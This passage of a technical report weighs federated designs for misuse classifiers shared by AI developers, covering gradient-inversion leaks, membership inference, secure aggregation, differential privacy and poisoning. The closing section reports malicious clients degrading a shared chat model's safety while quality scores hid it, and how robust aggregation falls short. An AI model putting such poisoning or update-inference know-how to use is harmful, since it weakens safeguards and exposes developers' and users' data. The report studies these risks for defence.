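| Model conditioned on a written policy | Updates to the shared model | The policy, if the developer wishes | Those that the policy spells out |
| Exchange of predictions | Scores on common prompts | The whole model | Any on prompts left out of the exchange |

### A shared encoder with private heads

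FedPer, the simplest of these designs, applies federated averaging only to the encoder. Each developer keeps its own head and can choose its own categories. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) points out that all clients need the same encoder architecture and input features. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) notes that keeping layers private reduces communication, but a language model's head is so small that the saving would be negligible.

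*Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021) presents FedRep, which trains the two parts one after the other. Let φ be the encoder, hₖ developer k's head and α the step size. One round goes as follows.

1. The coordinator sends φ to every developer.
2. Developer k holds φ fixed and takes many steps on its head: hₖ ← hₖ − α∇ₕFₖ(hₖ, φ).
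3. It then holds the head fixed and takes a few steps on its copy of the encoder: φₖ ← φₖ − α∇φFₖ(hₖ, φₖ).
4. The coordinator averages the encoders: φ ← (1/n) Σ φₖ.

With private heads, developers that label the same prompt differently can still train the shared encoder in the same direction. With a linear head and log loss, a training step moves the encoder's output for a prompt roughly in the direction (y − s)hₖ, where y is the label, s is the current score and hₖ is developer k's head. Suppose the exploit request scores 0.50, and A labels it misuse (1) while B labels it harmless (0). If they share a head h, A moves the output by 0.5h and B moves it by −0.5h, so the moves cancel. If A's private head is h and B's is −h, both move it by 0.5h. The encoder gets better at recognising exploit requests, and each developer's head determines whether to score them as misuse.

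This works only if the encoder's output can represent the distinctions on which developers disagree. Suppose the output is a single number, and each developer applies its own cut-off to it. Developers A and B both count malware as misuse and debugging as harmless, but A also counts exploit requests and not defamation, while B counts defamation and not exploit requests. A needs exploit requests to fall on the same side of its cut-off as malware and defamation to fall on the other side, and B needs the reverse. The encoder has to output two numbers to satisfy both.

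Real encoders output hundreds or thousands of numbers, so such a dead end is unlikely, but the developers' updates can still conflict. B gains nothing when the encoder separates exploit requests from debugging, so its updates may weaken that separation while improving other distinctions. Client drift also affects the encoder, as it does a fully shared model.

Collins and colleagues proved for a linear model that FedRep finds the right encoder if each client has on the order of d/n + log n examples, where d is the number of input features and n the number of clients. A client that trains alone needs on the order of d examples, so training together would reduce the number each of five developers needs by at most about a factor of five. The proof also requires the clients' heads to differ enough to cover every dimension of the encoder's output, and five heads with one output each can cover at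 most five. A misuse classifier's heads can cover more because they have an output for each category, and a pretrained encoder starts with many useful features.

Each client tested its model on its own kind of data. The table gives average accuracy for classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10), where each of 100 clients held two or five of the ten classes, and for classifying the sentiment of tweets by 183 authors.

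| Method | Photographs, 2 classes | Photographs, 5 classes | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 89.8% | 70.7% | 69.9% |
| FedAvg | 42.7% | 51.8% | 52.8% |
| FedAvg, then each client retrains the head | 87.7% | 73.7% | 71.9% |
| FedPer | 87.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| FedRep | 87.7% | 75.7% | 72.4% |

Retraining the head after ordinary FedAvg works almost as well as the specialised methods, so developers could start with that. When each client had only two classes, clients did best training on their own, because telling two classes apart is easy. The clients held different classes but did not label the same picture differently, so the results provide little evidence about conflicting definitions.

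A private head needs local examples of misuse. A developer with no romance-fraud cases can't train its head to detect romance fraud, however good the shared encoder is, and a developer with only ten can't do so reliably.

Private heads protect a developer's decisions quite well between releases. If B relabels its logs, A's scores change only through the encoder, and A can keep the old encoder for as long as it likes. When A switches, it has to refit its head first, because the old head's weights were fitted to the old encoder's outputs. A developer that has missed several rounds also has a head fitted to an old encoder, which is one reason to train the head before the encoder in each round.

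### Ten drug companies with a common trunk

Competing companies have already used this design on a large scale. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the MELLODDY project, in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained a model to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests (assays). The companies shared a trunk, the layer that turns a molecule's chemical fingerprint into a numerical representation, and each kept a private head with one output per assay. The platform identified assays only by column number, so competitors did not learn what a company was testing for.

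All ten companies took part in every round. They combined gradients after every training step, which avoids the client drift caused by several local steps. They used a common manual and software package to prepare their data the same way. According to *MELLODDY* (2022), the data covered more than 21 million molecules, 40,000 assays and 2.6 billion measurements.

Every company's models improved. Oldenhof and colleagues report typical gains of 4% for classification and 2% for predicting numerical values. These percentages are shares of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one, so a classification score of 0.70 would rise to about 0.71. The range of molecules for which the models gave confident predictions grew by 10%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* calls the improvements modest. *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early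 Drug Development* notes that even companies that contributed large volumes of data benefited, and that the gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug. Computing for the last of three yearly runs cost about $1.2 million.

MELLODDY is good evidence that rivals can organise such a project. The companies agreed on how to prepare data, had an outside firm audit the platform, and required at least three companies to review later code changes for security. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a later pilot in which five companies use the same approach for antibodies and other biologic drugs.

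It is weaker evidence about how well a misuse classifier would learn. Each assay had its own output, so two companies never gave contradictory labels for the same output. Molecules also don't change to avoid detection, as people misusing a model might. The companies left out assays with too little data, and the same rule would exclude many rare kinds of misuse. The trunk was a small network trained from scratch, and a misuse classifier built on a pretrained encoder would gain less from sharing. The published gains are in accuracy and don't show how much a company's individual predictions changed between yearly runs.

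Two of MELLODDY's options would suit AI developers. Companies could agree to share the outputs for certain commercial assays in a "catalogue" head, which only contributors to those assays received. Developers could do the same for categories they define alike, much like the category-wise averaging described earlier. A developer with few fraud cases would then get a working fraud output. Each company could also choose between its own model and the joint one for each assay, based on results on a separate dataset.

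### A personal model tied to the shared one

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, let each client train two complete models. One is the ordinary shared model w, which the clients train with FedAvg or another federated method. The other is a personal model vₖ, which never leaves the client. Developer k chooses it to minimise

Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2) · ‖vₖ − w*‖²

where w* is the best shared model. The penalty is the same as in FedProx, but FedProx uses it to train a single model for everyone. With λ = 0 each developer trains alone, and as λ grows the personal model approaches the shared one.

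In the earlier two-developer example, the coding developer's optimum is 0, the chat developer's is 1 and the best shared value is 0.80. With λ = 1, the coding developer's personal value is 0.40 and the chat developer's is 0.96. The coding developer's loss falls from 0.32 to 0.08.

Ditto also limits how much a developer's model depends on who else takes part. If the shared optimum moves, the personal model moves λ/(aₖ + λ) times as far, where aₖ is the curvature of developer k's loss. When the coding developer leaves, the shared value rises from 0.80 to 1.00, but the chat developer's personal value rises only from 0.96 to 1.00. The coding developer's loss is less curved, so its personal value moves half as far as the shared value.

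This formula gives Ditto an advantage for rare categories. If a developer's logs contain nothing relevant to a weight, aₖ is zero and the personal model takes the shared value unchanged. In the romance-fraud example, the best shared weight on typical fraud wording was 0.67, and the five developers without fraud cases saw the wording only in harmless chats. With λ = 1, they would each keep a weight of 0.61, whereas the weight in a fully private head would drop to 0.

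The method roughly doubles local computation and storage, as Brännvall notes, which large companies can handle. Choosing λ is harder, because a developer wants to follow the group on some categories but not on others, and a single value applies to all of them. A developer could perhaps use a separate λ for each category's head weights.

### Clusters of developers with similar rules

If the developers fall into a few groups with similar data, each group can train its own model. The best-known method is the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), introduced in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Chung and colleagues, 2020). The coordinator sends every developer several models. Each developer trains the one with the lowest loss on its data, and the coordinator averages the updates for each model separately. The proof that IFCA converges quickly assumes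 a good starting point, but in experiments it also worked from random starting points when several were tried.

IFCA also requires the number of clusters as an input. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) compared it with a method that doesn't require it. The two methods did about equally well when the data had two clusters and IFCA was set to two. When the data had five clusters but IFCA was set to two, its errors were much larger.

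For misuse logs, a worse problem is that a high loss does not show why a model fits badly. A developer with unusual customers may leave a cluster even though it agrees with the others on every label, and both sides then lose useful examples. *FedRC* (Guo, Tang and Lin, 2024) argues that clients should be in separate clusters only if they label similar inputs differently, which is called concept shift. Guo, Tang and Lin gave 100 clients photographs with three conflicting labellings, 20 image styles and uneven class proportions. IFCA and three other methods failed to separate the three labellings, and IFCA tended to group data by class label instead.

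FedRC measures how well an example fits a cluster by the ratio P(y | x)/P(y), the probability that the cluster's model gives the label divided by the label's frequency in the cluster. Suppose fraud makes up 1% of a cluster's data and the model gives the fraud label a probability of 0.30 on a newcomer's fraud case. The ratio is 30, so the case fits well even though fraud is rare in the cluster. If the newcomer labels a prompt harmless and the model gives that label a probability of only 0.05, the ratio is about 0.05, which suggests that the newcomer and the cluster define the label differently.

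Five or ten developers can label the same invented prompts and form clusters based on how closely their labels agree, so they have little need for a clustering algorithm. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* finds that applied work mostly groups clients using additional information of this kind, while theoretical work tends to infer the groups from model updates or losses.

With so few developers, however, clusters soon become too small to be useful. In the exploit example, B and C would form one cluster and A would be alone. A would get its score of 0.95 for the exploit request but lose the others' malware examples, even though all three agree on how to label them. If B then left, C would be alone too. It would be better to cluster only the head for the disputed category and train everything else together.

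Clusters also have to change when developers change their rules. *Shift Happens* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025) reassigns clients to specialised models as their data change, but covers only covariate and label shift, because detecting concept shift typically requires labelled data or expert knowledge. A developer that moves to another cluster gets a different model, so many of its decisions may change at once.

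### Conditioning one model on each client's data

A single model can give different developers different scores if it also receives information about the developer. In Brännvall's method, each client makes a table of its examples' features and labels and calculates the table's 32 largest eigenvalues, which measure how much the data vary along their main directions. These numbers go into the model just before its final layers and never leave the client.

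Brännvall compared this model with several of the other designs under concept shift, using the permuted-label test described earlier but with CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two to five groups of clients, where each group has its own label permutation.

| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 66.8 | 61.8 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
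| FedAvg | 40.8 | 30.4 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Ditto | 76.7 | 72.5 | 68.5 | 66.1 |
| IFCA, with the true number of groups | 41.1 | 53.5 | 71.7 | 57.4 |
| One model for each true group | 79.5 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 72.8 |
| Model conditioned on statistics | 80.8 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 78.8 |

Ditto beat training alone by about ten percentage points in every column, so clients with contradictory labels can still learn useful features from one another. IFCA did no better than FedAvg with two groups, and Brännvall thinks its good result with four groups was due to a lucky start.

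The conditioned model's lead is less convincing than it looks. Permuting the labels only reorders some columns of a client's table, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The 32 numbers could therefore differ between clients only because each had a different sample of photographs, and the model probably learned to recognise clients by them. A client number might have worked as well, and a new client's eigenvalues would not show which permutation it used. Brännvall also trained the model on pooled data and left federated rounds to future work.

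In a milder test, groups sorted pictures of clothing by different criteria, so the eigenvalues could reflect which criterion a group used. The conditioned model reached 95.0%, the same as separate models for the true groups. But Brännvall warns that eigenvalues may reveal little about changes in rare classes. Two developers that disagree on the label for one conversation in 10,000 would have almost identical statistics.

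### Classifiers that read the policy

A policy-conditioned classifier reads the developer's written rules together with the prompt. During training, each developer adds its own policy to its labelled conversations, and only the model updates leave the company. The exploit request with A's policy and the same request with B's policy are different inputs, so one model can score them 0.95 and 0.05. In principle, this removes the label conflict. A developer could also change its rules without retraining the model or affecting the other developers.

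In practice, a policy leaves many labels undecided. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the full Bluesky policy, then had two team members judge which decision was better on posts where the models disagreed. The team members' agreement was only fair (kappa 0.27). They preferred the same decision on 40% of the posts that one model called rude and the other acceptable. A classifier can't learn the right label from the text if people can't identify it from the text.

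Models also differ in how well they apply a policy. Shieldstral, a safety model trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of 1,000 random posts, although people judged only 2.7% of them unsafe. Its precision was 7%, compared with 22% for the general-purpose Mistral model it is based on.

With only five developers, joint training uses only five policies, so the model could also learn to identify each developer from its policy text without learning to apply the rules. It would then do well until a developer edited its policy. Developers could check for this by reversing one rule in a policy and seeing whether the relevant decisions change. Training on many invented variants of each policy might prevent the problem.

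A developer can also show the model past decisions instead of written rules. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches in September 2026. To test the use of past decisions, they gave each model ten typical posts for each label, plus ten safe ones. The scores are for the random posts.

| Model | F1 with written policy | F1 with examples | Cost of using examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 2.7 times the price |
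| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 32 times the price |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | About 6.5 times slower |

The sample contained so few unsafe posts that even the difference for Gemma 4 could be due to chance. The choice of examples mattered more. When the examples were the past posts most similar to the one under review, the models flagged far too many posts, especially as rude. Written rules seem the better default because they cost less, and developers could add a few private examples for cases the rules don't settle. Text-only examples would cost less than these posts, many of which contained images.

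Both approaches cost too much to run on every conversation. Applying the full policy to 4,000 posts with Gemini 3.5 cost about $49. At that price, checking ten million conversations a day would cost more than $120,000 a day. Developers could use such a model to label training data or review borderline cases, and train a smaller classifier for the rest. But if the smaller classifier didn't take the policy as an input, it would again need a private head or something similar.

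### Exchanging predictions instead of parameters

Federated distillation lets developers use entirely different model architectures, whereas the designs so far require them to share at least part of one. Each developer trains whatever model it likes on its own logs and uses it to score a common set of public or invented prompts. The coordinator combines the scores, and each developer then trains its model to match both the combined scores and its own labels. *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* (2020) describes an early version, FedMD, in which clients design their networks independently. Developers also send much less data, because scores for 20,000 prompts in ten categories are 200,000 numbers, while a language model has billions of parameters.

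Averaging predictions does not resolve disagreements. With the earlier weights, the combined score for the exploit request is again 0.50. But the coordinator can now see where developers disagree, because it has each developer's score for each prompt. The group can leave out prompts with widely differing scores and learn from one another only on the rest. Each developer then relies on its own labels for the disputed prompts.

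Seven drug companies also tried this approach in a test of Effiris, a platform from the software organisation Lhasa Limited. Their models predicted the activity of more than 300,000 public molecules, and Lhasa combined the predictions. For each biological target, it kept the 10,000 active and 10,000 inactive molecules with the most decisive predictions and trained a new model on them.

Bassani, Brigo and Andrews-Morger (2023), in *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*, evaluated the result for the drug company Roche, using molecules Roche had tested since 2020. For all five targets, adding the combined predictions to Roche's own data widened the range of molecules with confident predictions, but accuracy improved less. The best model for two targets was trained on Roche's data alone, and the best for two others was a federated model refined with Roche's data. The comparison was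 not quite even, because the Effiris scores left out molecules for which the model was unsure, which helped Effiris. On the other hand, Roche tuned the settings of its own models but could not tune those of Effiris.

Lhasa Limited's *Using privacy preserving federated learning to enable pre competitive cross industry knowledge* (2023) reports a similar pattern. Coverage rose from 50% to 71%, while the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. Two biological properties did not benefit, mainly because all the contributing companies' private data had a strong bias, and combining predictions can't correct an error that every participant makes.

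The common prompts also limit what developers can learn from each other. For one of Roche's targets, the companies' models found only 5,085 suitable active molecules among the 300,000, about half the number Lhasa wanted. The public molecules overlapped little with Roche's own. Invented prompts could have the same shortcomings. If none of them resembles a new kind of attack, a developer that has learned to detect that attack cannot pass the knowledge on.

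## What updates reveal, and how a competitor could cheat

Whoever receives a developer's update can sometimes reconstruct part of the text used to compute it, even though the update itself contains no text. Cryptography can hide the individual updates and reveal only their sum, and added noise can limit how much any one conversation affects the result. A sum of updates from five or ten developers hides much less than a sum from thousands of phones. Hiding the updates also makes it harder to catch a developer that sends harmful ones or contributes nothing.

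### How an update gives away text

Suppose the encoder is frozen, so developers train only the head, and one developer takes a single training step on one conversation. Let φ be the encoder's output, s the score and y the label, which is 1 for misuse and 0 for harmless. With log loss, the gradients are

- (s − y)φ for the head's weights
- s − y for the head's bias, a constant that the head adds before it calculates the score

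Dividing the weight gradient, (s − y)φ, by the bias gradient, s − y, gives φ exactly. The sign of s − y also reveals the label, because it is negative for misuse and positive for a harmless conversation. Someone with the same encoder can then search for a text that produces φ.

If the step uses a batch of several conversations, the developer averages their gradients, and an attacker can no longer separate them using the head's gradient alone. But if developers also train the encoder, the update includes a gradient for each of its layers. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, many of these gradients combine the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker can check which tokens fit these combinations and reassemble the text. The first layer, which looks up the numbers for each token, leaks most directly, because its gradient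 is zero for every token that isn't in the batch.

Averaging hides an unusual conversation less well than a typical one. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 harmless conversations and one that uses a new kind of attack, and the classifier gives all of them a score of 0.0001. Each harmless conversation contributes 0.0001φ to the head's gradient, where φ is the conversation's representation, so together they contribute at most 0.1 times the length of a typical φ. The attack contributes almost the full length of its own φ. The head's update is then close to a scaled copy of the attack's representation, and developers would least like to reveal a trick that gets past their safeguards.

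### What attacks have recovered

In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked two of Google's models, a small chat model and a text encoder. The encoder performed yes/no classification, a task close to misuse detection. They assumed that the coordinator follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the updates. Each text was 16 tokens long, or about a dozen words. The table gives the percentage overlap between original and reconstructed tokens (ROUGE-1). "Noise" means that a random number was added to each element of the gradient, with a standard deviation of 0.00001.

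| Texts per update | Encoder | Encoder, noise | Chat model | Chat model, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8 | 48.1 | 98.8 | 97.4 |
| 2 | 87.8 | 27.9 | 98.9 | 89.8 |
| 4 | 80.9 | 20.4 | 99.1 | 92.9 |
| 8 | 71.0 | 21.3 | 92.2 | 83.9 |
| 16 | 60.3 | 22.3 | not tested | not tested |

Larger batches and noise both protected the encoder better than the chat model. At a noise level of 0.001, the overlap for the chat model fell to 71% for a batch of one text and 19% for a batch of eight. An older attack achieved an overlap of about 20% on the encoder, and much of an overlap that small may be common words. In a separate test, noise levels up to 0.01 had little effect on the chat model's accuracy, so developers could probably add noise at 0.001 without losing much accuracy.

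However, noise that stops one attack may not stop another. An earlier attack on the chat model recovered nothing once any noise was added, but TIGER still recovered most of the text.

With longer texts, the attack on the encoder found many of the right tokens but often put them in the wrong order. For one text of 256 tokens, the overlap with the original was 65%, but only 27% by a measure that also counts order. A jumbled list of words can still reveal a name or the virus someone asked about.

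Taking several local steps before sending an update gives little protection against reconstruction of the training text. *SOMP* (2026) reconstructed film reviews from updates to GPT-2. The reconstructions overlapped with the originals by 99.1% when the client passed over its data twice, and still by 95.7% after 20 passes. The overlap was highest at the smallest learning rate. When each step is small, the model barely moves during local training, so the update stays close to a multiple of a single gradient, which makes reconstruction easier. The same small steps help averaging work because they reduce client drift.

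In the same paper's tests on a 6-billion-parameter language model, the overlap for film reviews fell from 99.5% with one review per batch to 88.4% with eight. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) recovered up to 92.9% of the training text from classifiers built on BERT, an older type of text encoder. Its attack was tested on batches of up to 128 texts, and still worked when the client froze the first layer and randomly switched off parts of the network during training. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a single training step, just by observing an honestly trained network.

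An AI developer's update would combine far more text than most of these. Kalikman and colleagues note that their method works best when the update covers fewer tokens than the count of numbers representing each token, which is usually several hundred to several thousand. Ten local steps, each on 32 conversations of 1,000 tokens, would cover 320,000 tokens, so an attacker is unlikely to recover a developer's logs in bulk. The risk is greater for rare categories and for rounds in which a developer trains on only a few new examples.

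### Checking whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. A model usually fits its training examples slightly better than similar new ones, so an unusually confident score suggests that it was trained on that example. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that attackers often query the shared model for such scores, and that some also insert manipulated training examples and watch how the model's loss changes.

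The attacker must already have the record, which limits the harm. But finding a record in a misuse classifier's training data shows that some developer logged that conversation, perhaps as evidence of a crime. A competitor that has discovered a jailbreak could also test whether anyone else has logged it. This is hard to do reliably, because the classifier may also be confident about a prompt it never saw if it trained on many similar ones.

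Membership inference needs only the finished classifier, which every participating developer receives. Hiding the updates during training therefore does not prevent it.

### Hiding updates in a sum

In a common version of secure aggregation, every pair of developers agrees on a secret random number for each parameter. One developer adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the coordinator can read only the sum of the updates. Suppose A, B and C have updates of 5, 2 and 1 for one parameter. A and B share the secret number 7, A and C share −3, and B and C share 4.

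- A sends 5 + 7 − 3 = 9
- B sends 2 − 7 + 4 = −1
- C sends 1 + 3 − 4 = 0

The coordinator adds these and gets 8, the correct sum, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. In practice, the secret numbers come from such a large range that a single message reveals nothing about the update inside it. If a developer drops out halfway, its secret numbers no longer cancel, so these protocols need a way to remove them. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which deals with hospitals, assumes enough clients stay active to remove them together.

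The sum of the updates can reveal a lot when there are few developers. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) proves that clients who collude with the coordinator learn the sum of the honest clients' updates and nothing more. With five developers, three who collude learn only the combined update of the other two, but four can subtract their own updates from the total and get the fifth developer's update exactly. *An Efficient and Multi-private Key Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2023) likewise states that its protocol protects a client only if at least one other client does not collude.

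The four may not need the coordinator's help, because every developer receives the new shared model and can usually calculate the sum of the updates from it. In a group of three, each developer can subtract its own update from that sum to get the combined update of the other two.

Sometimes the summed update exposes one developer's contribution without collusion. If only one developer has examples of romance fraud, the combined update to that category's weights may come almost entirely from that developer. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) argues that with secure aggregation nobody can trace leaked information to a particular participant. That claim is doubtful for AI developers, because a leaked fragment about companion apps or penetration testing would often point to one company. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested summed updates to an 8-billion-parameter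 Llama model and found that the server could still learn what kind of data the clients held.

### What an absence exposes

Most secure aggregation protocols protect a single round, but training takes many. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler and colleagues, 2021) showed how a coordinator can compare rounds to estimate one participant's update. Suppose A, B and C take part in one round and their updates sum to 8. C misses the next round, and the sum is 7.1. If A's and B's updates have hardly changed, the coordinator can subtract to estimate C's update as 0.9, close to the true value of 1.

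When a different developer misses each round, the sums can reveal every developer's update. If A and B attend one round, B and C the next, and A and C a third, and the sums are 7, 3 and 6, then A's update is (7 + 6 − 3)/2 = 5. Subtraction gives 2 for B and 1 for C. This is exact only if the updates do not change between rounds, so the risk is greatest late in training, when the model has almost converged. So and colleagues showed that if the coordinator picks participants at random, it can recover every client's model after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of clients, which could be quite soon with five developers.

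Their remedy is to have clients attend in fixed groups. If six developers form three pairs and both members of a pair always attend together, the coordinator can learn no more than the sum of a pair's updates. But when one member is absent, the other has to miss the round too, which leaves more data out of training. AI developers could instead postpone the round until everyone can attend, which also avoids the bias from uneven attendance.

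### Differential privacy and whom it protects

Secure aggregation hides who sent what, but it puts no limit on what the sum or the finished model reveals. Differential privacy does. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one protected unit, and let M be the training method, which includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

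P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Including the unit can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and at most 148 times as likely when ε = 5, apart from a small allowance δ.

The guarantee depends on what counts as a unit:

- Record-level privacy protects one conversation.
- User-level privacy protects all of one person's conversations.
- Client-level privacy protects everything one developer holds.

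User-level and client-level privacy are the same in studies where each client is one person's phone, but very different when each client is an AI developer. Record-level privacy may be too weak, because people who misuse a model, and their victims, often appear in many conversations. If each conversation has an ε of 0.1, a person with 20 conversations has an ε of 2. User-level privacy avoids this, but the developer must know which conversations belong to the same person. Someone with accounts at three developers has weaker protection than any single developer's ε indicates.

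To provide the guarantee, developers clip each unit's contribution to a maximum length C, sum the contributions, and add random noise to each parameter of the sum, typically with standard deviation C. Dividing the sum by the number of units n also divides the noise by n. Over d parameters, the noise then has a length of about C√d/n, while the averaged update has a length of at most C. The table gives the ratio of these two lengths for an adapter with a million parameters.

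| Protected unit | Units per round | Noise compared with the largest possible update |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 | 200 times as long |
| Developer | 10 | 100 times as long |
| User | 10,000 | a tenth as long |
| Conversation | 100,000 | a hundredth as long |

Noise does less harm than its length suggests, because its direction is random and it partly averages out over the rounds. Client-level privacy is still impractical with five or ten developers, and it would defeat the purpose of joint training. With a small ε, the classifier would have to be much the same whether or not the only developer with romance-fraud cases took part, so it could learn very little from those cases.

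Record-level and user-level privacy are feasible because large developers have millions of conversations and users, but the added noise still makes rare categories harder to learn. Suppose a developer trains for 1,000 steps, each on a random 1% of its conversations. A category with ten examples can contribute at most 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 clipping lengths in its direction, while the noise in that direction adds up to about √1,000, or 32 clipping lengths. A category with one example can contribute at most 10, so the noise would be about three times as large as the signal.

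If the coordinator adds the noise, developers have to trust it with their raw updates. With secure aggregation, each of the five developers can instead add a fifth of the noise variance before sending its update, so the sum has the full variance. But if four developers collude and subtract their own noise, the remaining developer is protected only by its own share. To guard against this, each developer must add the full variance, which makes the standard deviation of the noise in the sum √5, or about 2.2, times as large.

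### The cost in accuracy

*Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) measured this drawback for a classifier that detects grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Each client was one person. A frozen BERT encoder turned the chat messages into numbers, and the clients trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. Because most people never meet a predator, each client also received a small, balanced set of public examples.

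| Privacy method | F1 | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 3% |
| Record-level, each client adds noise in training | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 4% |
| User-level, server adds noise to the sum | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 3% |
| Noise added to the encoded messages | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 2% |

Both the record-level and the user-level version used an ε of 1. The record-level figure does not count repeated participation by the same client, so the real protection is weaker. User-level privacy reduced accuracy less here because the server added noise once to the sum of many clients' updates, while the record-level version added noise to each person's small dataset. An AI developer has far more records than one person's phone, so record-level privacy should reduce accuracy less for a developer.

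The record-level version caught as many predators as the version without privacy, and its lower F1 came from more false alarms. Even a false-positive rate of 3% would be far too high for a developer with millions of conversations a day. The grooming examples came from chats with adults who posed as children to catch offenders, so accuracy on real cases could differ.

An earlier study, *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (Leonidou, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2022), found a greater loss in a simulation of 628 clients with 100 tweets each, half of them harmful. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random harmful tweet scores higher than a random harmless one, and guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 85% without differential privacy, 80% with ε = 5 and 75% with ε = 3. With ε = 1.5 it was about 20% lower than without differential privacy, and at still smaller values some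 runs failed completely.

The guarantee in that study was also fairly weak, since δ was 0.001. A method that simply published each client's tweets with probability 0.001 would still satisfy it, and with 628 clients, almost half of all runs would publish at least one client's tweets. Leonidou and colleagues used a small recurrent network, an older design, and trained far more parameters than the grooming study's linear classifier has. Training only a head or a small adapter on a pretrained encoder probably explains part of the improvement since then, though the two studies used different data and measures.

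### When updates and models count as personal data

Under EU law, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify a person from them by any means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB (2024), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in an opinion on AI models that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A developer that calls its model anonymous needs evidence that nobody can extract personal data from it by reasonable means, and that its outputs do not relate to people in the training data. The opinion mentions membership inference as a realistic way to obtain information from a model.

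Updates have no general exemption either. In a paper on federated learning, Spain's data protection authority and the EDPS warn against assuming that the exchanged updates or the resulting model are anonymous (AEPD, 2025). RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a UK government blog post presenting a regulator's view, recommends adding other privacy technologies if the updates could indirectly expose identifiable people.

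It is easier to argue that a misuse classifier is anonymous than that a chatbot is, because the classifier outputs only scores and can't reproduce a conversation. The argument is weaker for a single developer's update than for the finished classifier, because the update reflects fewer people and may come from a handful of new examples. If an update contains personal data, sending it is subject to the same legal limits as sending the logs.

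Some of the logs also contain sensitive data, such as the illnesses that users of the dating apps disclosed. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest, the special restrictions on sensitive data apply to the whole dataset, even if only one item is sensitive. Developers should therefore filter out conversations containing sensitive data before training, and test the updates and the classifier for leaks before assuming that either is anonymous.

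### Harmful updates

A participant might also send updates that make the classifier worse, which is called poisoning. A company could do this deliberately, for example to make its rivals' classifiers block more honest customers. It can also happen without the company's knowledge, because anyone can send prompts to a public chatbot. Outsiders could try to fill a developer's logs with conversations that its reviewers are likely to mislabel.

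A few malicious participants can make a shared model much less safe. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama chat model with some clients training on harmful conversations. The model's safety score fell from 91 to 61 when two of the ten clients were malicious, and to 52 when three were. With two malicious clients, its score for general chat quality rose slightly, from 2.72 to 3.18, so a coordinator that checked only quality would have missed the problem. A misuse classifier might react differently, but it could also score well on average while missing one kind of attack.

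Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates. Suppose five developers send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and −10 for one parameter, and the last is malicious. The mean is −1.84, but the median is 0.2, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is 0.17.

The median and trimmed mean also discard useful updates about rare categories. If one of five honest developers has romance-fraud cases and sends an update of 1 for that category, while the other four send 0, the mean is 0.2 but the median and trimmed mean are both 0. The classifier then learns nothing from the only developer that has examples. An honest specialist can't be distinguished from an attacker by the update values alone. Applying the rule only to developers that have the category doesn't help when there is just one.

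Clipping, which caps the size of each update, is a compromise. With a cap of 1, the romance-fraud update passes unchanged. In the first example, the malicious −10 becomes −1, and the mean is −0.04 instead of −1.84. This is much better, but the malicious update still cancels the honest developers' progress.

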